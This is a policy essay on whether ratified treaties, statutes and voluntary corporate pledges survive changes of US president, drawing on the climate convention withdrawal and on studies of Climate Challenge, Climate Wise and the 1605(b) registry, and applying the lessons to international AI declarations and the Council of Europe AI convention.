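The Senate approved the climate convention in October 1992 without opposition. Inside Climate News' *As the Trump Administration Withdraws From Climate Treaties, Legal Scholars Debate* gives the vote as 92–0, but in Just Security's *Legal and Practical Implications of the U.S. Withdrawal from the U.N. Framework*, Sue Biniaz, a former American climate negotiator, and the law professor Jean Galbraith call it a voice vote, which would leave no tally.

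On 7 January 2026 Trump ordered withdrawal from the convention and dozens of other international bodies. The order defined withdrawal from UN bodies as ceasing to take part in or fund them, which left some doubt about whether he meant a formal exit, until the UN received written notice on 27 February 2026. Under Article 25 of the convention, the exit takes effect on 27 February 2027, according to the United Nations' *C.N.102.2026.TREATIES-XXVII.7 (Depositary Notification)* (2026). In December 2026 the United States is therefore still a party to the convention, though it is outside the Paris Agreement. Nevitt and Patel write that no other country has left the convention.

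| Agreement | How the United States accepted it | Hostile president takes office | Commitment ends | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kyoto Protocol | Signature only | January 2001 | March 2001, with Bush's letter | Under 8 weeks |
| Paris Agreement, first exit | President alone | January 2017 | 4 November 2020 | 3 years 9 months |
| Paris Agreement, second exit | President alone | January 2025 | 27 January 2026 | 1 year 1 week |
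| 1992 climate convention | President with Senate consent | January 2025 | 27 February 2027 (due) | 2 years 5 weeks |

The longest interval was for an agreement on which the Senate never voted. Under the second Trump administration, the US will have stayed in the convention a year longer than in the Paris Agreement, but only because Trump took longer to give notice. Both agreements require one year's notice, whether or not a country's legislature approved them.

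Being a party has also meant little in practice. Biniaz and Galbraith note that in 2025 the United States stayed away from key meetings and failed to submit a mandatory report on its greenhouse gas emissions. The American government also took no part in the November 2026 negotiations in Antalya. Democratic members of Congress went, on what one of them told Al-Monitor was a diplomatic mission (*US lawmakers will go to UN climate talks in Turkey*, 2026), but legislators cannot negotiate for the country. Of the four tests of survival, the convention still passes the one about the text, but the American government no longer affirms the promise or does what it requires.

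The convention's earlier history is better evidence that ratification protects an agreement. US membership survived five changes of party in the White House, and the first Trump administration stayed in the convention and took part constructively while leaving the Paris Agreement. Perhaps the Senate's vote discouraged withdrawal. But the convention also required very little. American negotiators had insisted that its aim of returning emissions to 1990 levels should not be legally binding, so a hostile president had little to gain by leaving. With only one treaty, we can't tell these explanations apart.

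The UN climate treaty's weak obligations also make the US withdrawal hard to challenge in court. Reuters' *Trump withdrawal from bedrock UN climate treaty raises legal questions* (2026) cites legal experts who think Congress has to approve the withdrawal. But anyone who sues must show a concrete injury, and Schonhardt explains that a state such as California would struggle to trace a particular loss to a treaty that contains no specific duty to cut emissions. Bradley expects a court that heard such a case would either call it a political question or side with Trump.

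### Whether a later president could rejoin

A country can return quickly under international law. It becomes a party to the convention 90 days after it deposits the necessary document, and can then join the Paris Agreement in another 30 days. A president who sent the papers on 20 January 2029 could have the United States back in the convention on 20 April and in the Paris Agreement on 20 May.

American law is less clear. *Rejoining Treaties* (Galbraith, 2020) argues that the Senate's consent normally survives withdrawal, so a president can use it again to rejoin. The 1992 resolution does not limit the Senate's consent to a single, unbroken period of membership. A president could also ask the Senate for a second vote, ask both houses of Congress for approval, or claim the power to join alone. Nevitt and Patel think relying on the 1992 vote is the most likely route and almost certain to work.

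Scientific American reports, however, that some legal experts do not think the Senate's consent lasts indefinitely after the country has left. DT Vollmer, a lawyer quoted in SEEC's *US will stand alone outside world's climate treaty*, warns that returning may be extremely difficult without the support of two-thirds of the Senate. Gerrard calls the question unsettled.

Galbraith's argument is stronger, at least against anyone who accepts that Trump could withdraw without the Senate's approval. If the 1992 vote permitted a president to join but did not oblige later presidents to stay, it is hard to see why one president's exit should cancel the permission. An opponent could reply that the Senate permitted only one ratification and that George H. W. Bush used that permission. That reading is possible, but it would let a president undo a Senate decision alone, which is awkward for someone defending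 the Senate's role.

Congress could settle the matter by withdrawing its permission. A bill introduced on 28 January 2026 would require the Senate's consent to join or rejoin any international climate agreement. According to Congress Docket's *No Climate Treaties Act of 2026* (2026), the bill went to the Committee on Foreign Relations the same day and had gone no further.

Only parties to the convention can join the Paris Agreement. If Galbraith is wrong, 34 senators could therefore keep the United States out of both agreements, even though Obama joined Paris without the Senate's consent. Trump may then have done more to obstruct a return to Paris by leaving the convention than by leaving Paris itself. If Galbraith is right, the Senate's 1992 vote is worth more now than it was while the United States was a member, because a successor could use it to rejoin the convention, although it could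 not stop Trump from leaving. Kyoto's supporters had no such vote to rely on because the Senate never approved the protocol.

### Do treaties last longer?

Climate agreements are unusually contentious, so judging ratification by them alone would be rash. The broadest evidence comes from Nyarko's *Giving the Treaty a Purpose* (*American Journal of International Law*, 2019). The working-paper version covers all 7,966 treaties and executive agreements signed and ratified between 1982 and 2012 that appear in *Treaties in Force*, the State Department's annual list. Nyarko counted an agreement as ended when it disappeared from the next year's list. To separate treaties from executive agreements, Nyarko used the numbers on the documents that presidents send to the Senate.

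He then applied survival analysis, a method that medical researchers use to compare how long patients live under different treatments. His main model, the Cox proportional hazards model, has the form

h(t | x) = h₀(t) · exp(x′β)

where h(t | x) is the risk that an agreement ends in year t, given that it has lasted until then. The baseline risk h₀(t) can rise or fall freely with age. The vector x holds the agreement's characteristics, including whether it is a treaty, and β measures how much each characteristic matters. If the coefficient on "treaty" is negative, treaties face a lower risk than similar executive agreements at every age.

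A small difference in the annual risk of ending adds up over time. For example, if executive agreements had a hypothetical 2 per cent chance of ending each year and treaties a 1 per cent chance, 67 per cent of the executive agreements and 82 per cent of the treaties would still be in force after twenty years.

Nyarko found that treaties last significantly longer, even after he controlled for other characteristics that might affect durability. The data included each agreement's subject, sorted into 38 categories, the president who signed it, and how hard it was for that president to get legislation through. Most agreements of both kinds survived. Roughly 1,500 of the agreements, about a fifth, appear to have ended during the period, judging from a statistic Nyarko calculated to choose between models.

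The study's relevance to Kyoto or Paris is limited, partly because its sample includes only agreements that took effect. A treaty that a president signs but never submits to the Senate, such as Kyoto, therefore does not count as a failure. A negotiator deciding whether to seek a Senate vote has to weigh the risk that the treaty will never take effect against the longer life of treaties that get through. That risk is large, since the Senate approved only 19 treaties during Obama's presidency.

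*Giving the Treaty a Purpose*, Cambridge University Press' summary of the published article, compares treaties with congressional-executive agreements, which rest on authority from both houses of Congress. The Paris Agreement may not belong to either group. Nevitt and Patel classify it as a sole executive agreement, which rests on the president's own powers, and Nyarko notes that some scholars think it does not fit any of the standard categories.

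The result also depends on what counts as the end of an agreement. Koremenos (2019), a political scientist who wrote a response to the article, describes Nyarko's measure as the chance that an agreement drops off the State Department's list. An agreement can drop off because it expired on schedule or served its purpose, and it can stay on while a government ignores it. By this measure, the climate convention had not ended in 2025.

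The hardest problem is selection bias. Presidents choose which agreements to send to the Senate, and they have good reason to send those that have wide support and that they expect to last. Such agreements might have lasted as long without a vote. Controlling for the subject and the president removes some of this bias, but two agreements on the same subject under the same president can still differ in how much support they had.

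Nyarko argues that because a Senate vote takes so much political effort, only a committed president will seek one, and other governments can therefore trust a treaty more. On this account, the vote partly reveals commitment that already existed. That helps a foreign government decide whom to trust, but it is much less useful to someone who hopes to strengthen a weak promise by getting it through the Senate, since winning the vote would not give a reluctant president the commitment that keeps the average treaty in force.

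### What predicts an exit

Nyarko's data show which kinds of agreement end but give little evidence of why governments leave. In *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?*, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2026) studied membership of formal international organisations, meaning bodies with a founding treaty, at least three member states, a secretariat and regular meetings. Using mainly news reports, they identified 387 withdrawals worldwide between 1914 and 2022, or three to four a year. By some calculations, governments carry out about 10 per cent of their threats to leave.

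Countries were more likely to leave an organisation when their preferences had moved away from those of other members and when their relative power was declining. Nationalism, populism and the organisation's authority did not consistently predict withdrawal. These findings are compatible with American climate policy, because many nationalist governments never leave any organisation and a single election can make one country an outlier.

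About half of the countries that left came back, often after a change in domestic politics or reforms in the organisation. Both played a part in the American record at UNESCO, the UN's educational and cultural agency. Ronald Reagan's administration left, George W. Bush's returned in 2003, Trump's left in 2018, Biden's returned in 2023, and Trump's is due to leave again on 31 December 2026. Party alone does not explain the sequence, since Clinton, a Democrat, spent eight years in office without rejoining. Bush reversed the exit of a fellow Republican, partly because UNESCO had reformed and partly to win international support after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

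These figures suggest that commitments between states are sturdier than the famous failures imply, and that exits are often temporary. The chance of return helps an organisation that will still exist in ten years, but it helps less when the promise covers a particular period. A country that missed Kyoto's 2008 to 2012 period, for example, cannot cut those years' emissions later.

None of this research covers non-binding agreements, which governments increasingly prefer. In *The Rise of Nonbinding International Agreements*, Bradley, Goldsmith and Hathaway (2023) argue that these agreements now overshadow both treaties and executive agreements, and that many of the most consequential American agreements of recent years have been wholly or largely non-binding. The executive branch has not collected them centrally or reported them systematically to Congress, and recent legislation has closed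 only part of the gap. Nyarko could measure how long treaties last because the State Department publishes a list of them every year. No such list exists for non-binding agreements, so nobody can yet calculate a comparable survival rate for international declarations on AI.

There are reasons to expect that rate to be lower. In *Nonbinding International Agreements*, a presentation to the Council of Europe, Hathaway lists why negotiators may prefer a binding text. Breaking a binding agreement can damage a country's reputation and provoke penalties from its partners even when no court will enforce it, and in some countries domestic courts will enforce it. But these consequences deter a president only if he wants to avoid them, and one who has campaigned against an agreement may regard foreign governments' anger as a sign of success.

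### Ratification compared with a statute

Ratification adds some protection, but much less than the usual lesson of Kyoto suggests. It would probably not have stopped Bush from withdrawing, though he would have had to give formal notice and wait out the period set by Kyoto's withdrawal clause. It might also have let a later president rejoin without a new Senate vote.

A federal statute is harder to undo than a treaty. A president can withdraw from a treaty on his own by sending a letter to the UN, but repealing a statute requires both houses of Congress to vote for repeal and the president to agree, or two-thirds of each house to override his veto. Congress can also override a treaty within the United States by passing a later law that conflicts with it, as Nevitt and Patel explain.

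If Congress had written Kyoto's 7 per cent target into American law, with penalties for power stations that exceeded their share, Bush's letter to the senators would not have been enough to end it. But Clinton had no realistic hope of such a law, because it needed a majority in a Congress that was passing the Knollenberg riders. A commitment can usually get this strongest form of protection only if it already has enough support in Congress.

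A president can also deprive a statute of much of its effect while it stays in force. The Clean Air Act sets no national limit on greenhouse gases and leaves much to the Environmental Protection Agency. The agency's rules on these gases rested on its "endangerment finding", a formal conclusion that the gases threaten public health and welfare. Trump's administration has repealed that finding without Congress amending the act. A law offers better protection when it sets out the duty in detail, leaves officials little discretion and lets someone outside the federal government sue to enforce it. State AI laws have a further advantage because the president does not appoint the officials who enforce them.

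## Programme evaluations: what companies' climate pledges did as governments changed

Before Kyoto, American companies were already promising presidents that they would limit greenhouse gases, and they continued to make such promises after Bush dropped the protocol. No treaty or statute obliged them to keep these promises, which makes their record the closest historical match to AI developers' pledges. Economists have compared companies that made these promises with companies that did not, which gives evidence on the hardest of the four tests, whether the promised conduct continued.

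### Five programmes under three presidents

Clinton's 1993 climate plan relied on voluntary programmes because Congress would not pass an energy tax. *Evaluating Voluntary Climate Programs in the US*, a 2007 draft by Morgenstern, Pizer and Shih, describes two of them. Climate Wise, which the EPA ran for manufacturers, asked each firm to estimate its emissions, pledge specific actions and report its progress. In return the EPA offered free technical advice and public recognition. The other programme was a registry where companies could report their own emission cuts. It was known as 1605(b), after the section of the Energy Policy Act of 1992 that created it.

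Climate Challenge covered electric utilities, the largest source of carbon dioxide. The Energy Department and the industry's trade associations signed a memorandum in April 1994, and 124 agreements with utilities followed. Each utility chose its own pledge, from cutting emissions below its 1990 level to funding a single project, and could leave without penalty. According to *Voluntary Agreements to Improve Environmental Quality* (Delmas and Montes-Sancho, 2009), the industry's main aim was to avoid regulation. The Energy Department encouraged this hope by saying that an effective voluntary effort might make legislation unnecessary.

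Bush added two programmes. Under Climate Leaders, the EPA asked individual firms to set targets. Under Climate VISION, the administration asked trade associations to do the same, with the Energy Department coordinating.

| Programme | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Climate Wise | 1993, Clinton | The EPA renamed it and moved it under its Energy Star programme in 1999–2000, under Clinton |
| Climate Challenge | 1994, Clinton | Its term ran out in 2000, under Clinton |
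| 1605(b) registry | 1992 act of Congress; first reports cover 1994 | The Energy Department tightened its rules in 2006, under Bush, and suspended it in 2011, under Obama |
| Climate Leaders | 2002, Bush | The EPA closed it in 2011, under Obama |
| Climate VISION | 2003, Bush | It lapsed under Obama |

No president in this period shut a predecessor's programme because he opposed climate policy. Clinton's two main programmes for industry had ended or changed their names before Bush took office, and Bush preferred voluntary action anyway. Obama wanted to go further than voluntary action, and from January 2010 a federal rule required large emitters to report their emissions, which left little need for the registry. The registry lasted the longest of the five programmes. It was the only one that Congress had written into law, and companies had to do less under it than under the others.

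The government's ability to keep its commitments weakened well before the presidency changed hands. Heo, Krutilla and Good (2009) note in *Can Voluntary Environmental Program Reduce Greenhouse Gas Emissions?* that limits on congressional funding made it difficult for the Energy Department to keep its promises to the utilities. The vaguely worded Knollenberg riders probably added to the difficulty.

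### The problem of who volunteers

Comparing the emissions cuts of a voluntary programme's members with those of other companies can easily mislead, because companies choose whether to join. Resources for the Future's *The Performance of Voluntary Climate Programs* explains that firms with more opportunities to cut are more likely to take part. A utility that already plans to replace an old coal plant with a gas plant, for example, can promise lower emissions at no extra cost. Evaluators may then credit the programme with a reduction that the utility had planned before it joined.

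The bias can also run the other way. Morgenstern and colleagues found that the plants in Climate Wise were larger and faster-growing than average, so a crude comparison of total emissions would make the programme look worse than it was. None of the studies below fully solves this problem, which economists call self-selection, but they handle it in different ways, so their agreement on the main point is more convincing.

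### Three studies of Climate Challenge

Welch, Mazur and Bretschneider (2000), in *Voluntary behavior by electric utilities*, studied the largest utilities east of the Rocky Mountains from 1995 to 1997. Members of the voluntary programme cut their carbon dioxide emissions no more than non-members did, and the utilities predicted to pledge the most cut the least. But the study covers only the first years of the programme and at most 50 companies, too few to reveal a small effect.

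Delmas and Montes-Sancho covered the whole programme and 132 utilities, 83 of which took part. In a two-stage model, they first estimated how likely each utility was to join from factors such as its size, its membership of the trade association and how its state's members of Congress voted on environmental bills. They then used that estimated likelihood, instead of actual participation, to explain carbon dioxide emissions per megawatt-hour. Overall, they found no significant difference between utilities that joined the programme and those that did not.

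They then separated the 62 utilities that had joined by the official ceremony in March 1995 from the 21 that joined later. The early joiners had significantly lower emissions per megawatt-hour than non-members, but the late joiners did not. Early joiners were more visible, faced more political pressure and had helped write the rules. Late joiners had previously spent less on pollution controls than even the utilities that never joined. Delmas and Montes-Sancho conclude that the late joiners mostly wanted the reputational benefit of membership.

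This account is plausible, but the evidence that early joiners really cut emissions is weaker than it looks. The paper models the level of emissions per megawatt-hour from 1996 to 2000, not the change since before the programme, so utilities that were already cleaner could appear to have improved. The size of the effect is also unclear, because the paper describes an average utility's fall from 0.69 to 0.204 tons per megawatt-hour as a 14.1 per cent decrease, when it is 70 per cent. The difference between early and late joiners is still relevant to AI, where companies signed the 2023 White House commitments in several waves.

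The third study is the most relevant to a change of government because its data cover 1990 to 2006, including six years under Bush. Heo and colleagues followed 358 power plants, 225 of which belonged to utilities that had joined at some point. They used a fixed-effects model, which compares each plant with itself over time. This controls for constant differences between plants, such as a location near a gas pipeline, but not for changes such as a new chief executive.

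While the programme was running, members' emissions per megawatt-hour fell by 44 pounds relative to non-members', but the difference was not statistically significant. After it ended, they were 67 pounds lower, a statistically significant difference equal to roughly 3 per cent of the average of about 2,100 pounds. Members also moved towards cleaner fuels in both periods.

Heo and colleagues suggest that investments from the 1990s took time to show results. If so, some of the promised conduct outlasted both the programme and the president who had started it, probably because companies don't remove new gas turbines after an election. But the estimates for the two periods are too close, given their margins of error, to show that the effect grew. Heo and colleagues acknowledge that growing public concern about the climate could also explain an increase. Plants that had to obey federal limits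 on nitrogen oxides cut their carbon dioxide by 80 pounds per megawatt-hour, so a binding rule on a different pollutant seems to have reduced carbon dioxide at least as much as the climate pledge did.

Membership seems to have made little difference to plants' total emissions, although the same paper reports an increase both during the programme and afterwards. The reported increase applies to a plant with almost no output, and in the model the effect of membership shrinks as output grows. At the average member's output, the effect is close to zero in both periods (0.166 − 0.013 × 13.76 ≈ −0.01 during the programme, and 0.410 − 0.030 × 13.76 ≈ 0 afterwards, on a logarithmic scale).

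### Manufacturers and the registry

Morgenstern and colleagues had better data on manufacturers, because the Census Bureau gave them access to confidential records of individual plants. They linked 377 Climate Wise participants to 2,311 plants, and 83 participants in the registry to 1,791 plants. For each of these plants, they found a non-participant that had been about as likely to join, based on size, growth, energy costs, region and industry. They compared how spending on fuel and electricity changed in each pair over the next one to three years.

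Both programmes had effects below 10 per cent, and probably below 5 per cent. Neither had a clear effect on fuel spending. Registry participants spent 4 to 8 per cent less on electricity, and the saving lasted at least three years. Climate Wise participants spent 3 to 5 per cent more on electricity, but the difference disappeared after two years. The study concludes that Climate Wise had at most a negligible effect on emissions.

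Matching accounts only for differences that the researchers can observe. The researchers also tried a method that allows for hidden differences, but it requires a factor that affects whether a plant joins but doesn't otherwise affect its energy use. They used the distance to the nearest EPA regional office and local membership of an environmental group, neither of which predicted joining well. The estimates for Climate Wise ran from a 76 per cent fall in electricity spending to an 82 per cent rise, depending on the year plants joined, and the researchers set them aside.

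Energy spending is an imperfect stand-in for emissions. A chemical plant that captured its nitrous oxide, a powerful greenhouse gas, would have cut its emissions without lowering its electricity bill. The study mentions such cuts in the chemical industry, so it may understate what Climate Wise achieved. Pizer, Morgenstern and Shih (2011) later published a version of the work as *The performance of industrial sector voluntary climate programs*.

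Morgenstern and colleagues cite a 2007 study by Lyon and Kim on electric utilities in the registry. Lyon and Kim modelled the decision to join separately from the outcome, as Delmas and Montes-Sancho did. Participants were larger than other utilities, and their emissions were higher and rising faster. Taking part had no measurable effect on their emissions per unit of electricity, and Lyon and Kim suggested that participation might be a form of greenwash.

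The registry's own totals looked much better. Companies and other organisations reported cutting or offsetting 212 million tonnes for 1998, about 3.2 per cent of US emissions, according to Engineered Systems' *Voluntary Greenhouse Gas Emission Reductions Continue to Rise*. Totals this high were possible because the rules let a company measure its cuts against a hypothetical case in which it had done nothing.

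The Natural Resources Defense Council's *Reported "Reductions," Rising Emissions* (2001) shows how utilities used that freedom. The NRDC, an environmental group, was campaigning for mandatory limits, but it worked from the companies' own filings. About 70 per cent of the cuts utilities reported for 1999 came from running nuclear plants as usual. Florida's FPL Group reported a cut of 18.3 million tons for that year, although its emissions had risen by 24.9 million tons since 1990.

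The NRDC also found four utilities that had promised to bring their total emissions back to 1990 levels or lower by 2000, a promise that outsiders can check.

- Cinergy's emissions were 40 per cent above the 1990 level by 1998.
- Niagara Mohawk reported a large fall, but only because it had sold its power stations.
- The Sacramento Municipal Utility District, which had promised a cut of 30 per cent, had reached 21 per cent by 1999.
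- The Salt River Project did not publish the figures needed to check its promise.

Only Sacramento had made clear progress, and all of this happened under the president who had received the promises.

Voluntary programmes do not always fail. The 33/50 programme asked companies to cut their releases of certain toxic chemicals by 33 per cent by 1992 and 50 per cent by 1995, and a careful study discussed by Morgenstern and colleagues found that it worked. But the result for the chemical industry reversed when a later study left out two substances that the Clean Air Act was phasing out anyway. Welch and colleagues suspected that Climate Challenge did worse because utilities did not face even an implied threat of regulation. If they were right, a voluntary pledge depends on a government that might otherwise legislate, and electing a president who clearly won't would weaken the pledge even if no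 one revoked it.

### Bush's 18 per cent target

The 18 per cent cut that Bush announced in 2002 applied to emissions per unit of economic output, known as emissions intensity. Such a target allows total emissions to grow as long as the economy grows faster:

emissions after ten years ÷ emissions now = (1 + g)¹⁰ × (1 − 0.18)

where g is the annual growth rate of the economy. With 3 per cent growth, this gives 1.344 × 0.82 = 1.10, so a country could meet the target in full while its emissions rose by 10 per cent. Total emissions would fall only if the economy grew by less than about 2 per cent a year.

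Intensity had also been falling for decades, as the economy shifted towards services and machines became more efficient. In a 2006 report, the Government Accountability Office (formerly the General Accounting Office) compared the target with official forecasts. In 2002 forecasters expected intensity to fall by 14 per cent without any new policy, so Bush was asking for 4 percentage points more. By 2006 they expected a fall of 17 per cent, mainly because energy prices had risen. That left a gap of 1 percentage point before most of the companies had reported any figures.

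The administration expected emissions to rise from 1,917 million tonnes (measured as carbon) in 2002 to 2,173 million in 2012 if the country met the target, an increase of 13 per cent, and to 2,279 million otherwise, an increase of 19 per cent. When thirteen industries announced their pledges under Climate VISION, Eileen Claussen of the Pew Center on Global Climate Change told the Los Angeles Times that the president's goal was "just business as usual". Her description was slightly unfair in 2003, but by 2006 it had become almost exactly right.

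Climate Leaders was stricter than Clinton's programmes in some respects. The EPA checked companies' emissions figures, visited sites, and expected each firm's target to be markedly better than the forecast for its industry. But by November 2005, only 38 of the 74 firms had set a target. The EPA estimated that the first 35 targets would together cut annual US emissions by less than 0.5 per cent, and it warned that other programmes might be counting the same cuts.

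Climate VISION was less strict. Fourteen of its fifteen groups had set numerical targets, but nine of those said meeting them might depend on federal help, such as tax incentives or lighter regulation. Only five groups had reported any emissions data. Neither agency had a written policy for dealing with participants that fell behind, and neither had expelled any.

Some promises carried over from one president to the next. The aluminium and semiconductor industries brought targets into Climate VISION that they had first agreed with the EPA under Clinton. But a company could also use a new programme to start again. Cinergy, which had promised Clinton's Energy Department that it would return to its 1990 emissions by 2000, promised Bush's EPA that it would cut emissions to 5 per cent below their 2000 level by 2010. If its emissions in 2000 were still about 40 per cent above the 1990 level, as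 in 1998, it could keep the second promise and remain about a third above the 1990 level. The EPA had a good reason to require recent starting years, which was to stop firms from claiming old cuts, but the rule also meant that earlier failures no longer counted. Anyone comparing a company's AI pledges under two presidents should check whether the later pledge drops an earlier missed target in the same way.

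The EPA Office of Inspector General (2008) reviewed the agency's voluntary greenhouse gas programmes near the end of Bush's presidency. It found that their reporting systems were neither transparent nor verifiable, and that their agreements set no consequences for firms that failed to report. It also considered the programmes unlikely to cut more than 19 per cent of their industries' projected 2010 emissions. Environmental Protection's *Study* (2008) reported that voluntary environmental programmes more generally fell short of expectations, based on nine studies pooled by the researchers Darnall and Sides. Darnall suggested that non-participants may sometimes set themselves more demanding goals.

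### American emissions in the Kyoto years

The United States signed the Kyoto Protocol with a target of 7 per cent below its 1990 emissions, averaged over 2008 to 2012. According to the EPA's emissions inventory, its emissions in those years averaged about 9 per cent above the 1990 level, before any allowance for forests or for credits the country might have bought abroad.

It came much closer than forecast, though. Official forecasts in the late 1990s put 2010 emissions about a third above the 1990 level, but they were only about 10 per cent above it. By 2012, emissions had fallen below their 2002 level, and the country had easily beaten Bush's intensity target.

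Voluntary programmes account for little of this fall in emissions, most of which came after the economy and the price of gas changed, while companies' pledges stayed the same. In 2007, after five years of Climate Leaders, emissions were still more than 15 per cent above the 1990 level. The recession then cut them by about 6 per cent in 2009 alone. Cheap shale gas also displaced coal, whose share of electricity generation fell from nearly half in 2008 to less than two-fifths in 2012. Federal fuel-economy standards and state requirements for renewable power helped as well, but it is difficult to say how much, because they took effect during the same years.

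The Bush White House nevertheless cited the falling intensity figures as evidence that its voluntary approach was working. Anyone who judges AI pledges by outcomes alone could make the same mistake.

### Defiance in 2017, retreat in 2025

Trump's two elections are a better test of how corporate pledges fare under a hostile president. After he announced in June 2017 that he would leave the Paris Agreement, more than a thousand companies, cities, states and universities signed a declaration called We Are Still In. Over the next few years, companies moved from modest efficiency goals to promises of net-zero emissions, usually by 2050. Large electric utilities made such promises too, although some soon fell behind the pace needed to keep them. Companies clearly continued to affirm their pledges after the change of government, but it was harder to judge whether they were acting on them because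 most of the deadlines were decades away.

After Trump's second election, companies behaved differently, at least in banking. The Net-Zero Banking Alliance, set up in 2021 with the United Nations' help, asked its members to align their lending with net-zero emissions by 2050. Between early December 2024 and 7 January 2025, the six largest American banks all left. Trump had not yet taken office, so no federal order can explain their departure.

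Republican state officials had been accusing financial firms of using climate alliances to collude against fossil fuel companies, which exposed members to lawsuits and the loss of state business. By late 2024, the banks could also expect the new administration to side with their accusers. In 2017, by contrast, a company could defy the president with little harm to its business and please many of its customers.

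Several banks that left the Net-Zero Banking Alliance said they would keep their own climate targets, but in February 2025 Wells Fargo abandoned its 2050 goal for the emissions it finances. HSBC and Barclays left the alliance that summer, although the British government still supported net zero. In October the remaining members voted to close the alliance.

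## Treaty texts: what international AI agreements ask of the United States

Nearly all international AI agreements are political commitments, so a president can drop them without a public announcement. The main exception is the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, a treaty the Biden administration signed in September 2024, four months before Trump returned to office. It is the closest formal match to Kyoto because the United States has signed it but not ratified it.

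### Summit declarations and the Seoul company commitments

The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration in England in November 2023. They agreed that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The governments promised to study the risks together and to develop policies in response, but they set no limit on any model and no deadline for acting, so it would be hard to prove that a government had broken the declaration.

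At the Seoul summit in May 2024, the leaders of ten countries, including the United States but not China, joined the EU in a similar declaration. Sixteen companies, among them Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, promised much more in the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each company would set thresholds at which a model's severe risks became intolerable, and publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France. If it could not keep the risks below its thresholds, it would not develop or deploy the model.

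Each company writes its own framework, including the thresholds by which outsiders would judge it, as countries write their own plans under the Paris Agreement. The British and South Korean governments announced the commitments, but the companies made them, so a new US president cannot revoke them.

The next summit took place in Paris in February 2025, three weeks after Trump's inauguration. According to Worldcrunch, diplomats usually settle a summit's final text over several weeks and leave only a few disputed points for the leaders. This time the American delegation under Vice President JD Vance refused to sign a statement on "sustainable and inclusive" AI, and Vance attacked Europe's regulation as excessive. Britain also refused, although the same Labour government had signed the Council of Europe's convention five months earlier.

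In February 2026 the Trump administration also joined more than 80 countries, including China, in endorsing the closing declaration of the New Delhi summit, which listed voluntary initiatives and contained no concrete commitments. Its earlier refusal to sign in Paris had not cancelled the American signatures on the Bletchley and Seoul declarations. Those declarations have no exit procedure, and a president who dislikes them can ignore them.

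In November 2026 six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web reported that the signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and agreed to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

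American companies have made promises alongside foreign governments in agreements that the United States has not joined. France could still object if a company broke its promise after an American election. But the largest American banks left the Net-Zero Banking Alliance, which had the United Nations' backing, when they expected Washington to turn hostile. No American change of government has yet tested the Paris Call or the Dumfries House Principles on AI, which followed in December 2026.

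### Understandings with China

Trump has also made his own arrangements with China. After Xi Jinping's state visit in September 2026, the White House announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", the term both leaders agreed to use for AI. It also announced a channel for communicating about incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that both governments confirmed the channel.

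Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. A later president could end the dialogue by sending nobody to the next meeting.

Biden's officials began a dialogue on AI with the Chinese government in Geneva in May 2024, but there was no second round of talks before he left office. Trump revived the dialogue under a new name.

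Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Bessent first spoke of "any military decisions" and then of "major military actions", which would exclude smaller operations. "Involved" is also vague, since it could mean that an officer approves each strike or only that someone switched the system on.

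Biden and Xi agreed in Lima in November 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The Shenzhen understanding extends a similar idea to other military decisions, although nothing obliged Trump to adopt it. When two rival governments fear the same accident, their shared interest may do more than a signed agreement to keep a commitment in place after an election.

| Text | Date | Accepted by | Legal force | US position | How a president could end US support |
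|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | None | Signed under Biden | Ignore it |
| Seoul Declaration | May 2024 | 10 countries and the EU | None | Signed under Biden | Ignore it |
| Seoul company commitments | May 2024 | 16 companies at first | None | Government not a signatory | Nothing to revoke |
| Council of Europe convention | September 2024 | 20 states and the EU have signed | Binding on parties once in force | Signed under Biden, not ratified | Declare that the US will not join |
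| Paris summit statement | February 2025 | About 60 countries and organisations | None | Refused under Trump | Nothing to revoke |
| New Delhi declaration | February 2026 | More than 80 countries | None | Endorsed under Trump | Ignore it |
| US–China dialogue and incident channel | September 2026 | US and China | None announced | Agreed by Trump | Stop taking part |
| Paris Call | November 2026 | 6 countries and 10 companies | None | Not signed | Nothing to revoke |
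| Shenzhen understanding | November 2026 | US and China | None announced | Agreed by Trump | Disregard it |

### What the Council of Europe convention requires of companies

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation with 46 member states, separate from the European Union. It opened its AI convention for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. The United States, which had taken part in the negotiations as an observer, signed that day. The convention requires each party to ensure that activities involving AI are consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law (Council of Europe, 2024). Each party must also set up independent oversight and, within two years of joining, report on what it has done.

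A party must apply the convention to its public authorities and to private actors working on their behalf, such as a firm that assesses benefit claims for a welfare agency. For all other private activity, Article 3 requires a party only to "address risks and impacts" in a way that fits the convention's purpose. It can do so by applying the convention's principles to companies or by taking "other appropriate measures", and it must declare which it has chosen.

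According to the official explanatory report, quoted in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (Stoyanova, 2025), those other measures can be "administrative and voluntary" and do not necessarily require new legislation. An American administration that ratified the convention could therefore try to cite AI developers' voluntary pledges as compliance. The treaty would then add little to those pledges, because its force in the private sector would depend on companies keeping them.

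Other parties could object. Stoyanova argues that the convention imposes positive obligations on states to regulate private actors, including through preventive measures. On that reading, a government could not rely on pledges that it knew companies were breaking. But the convention leaves disputes to negotiation or other peaceful means that the parties choose, so no court would automatically decide the question.

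The convention's exemptions further weaken its effect on frontier developers. It does not cover national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect national security. It also excludes research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. But many of the steps frontier developers have promised, such as testing models for dangerous capabilities, happen before release. A party could therefore comply fully with the convention while a laboratory on its territory trained a dangerous model without adequate tests.

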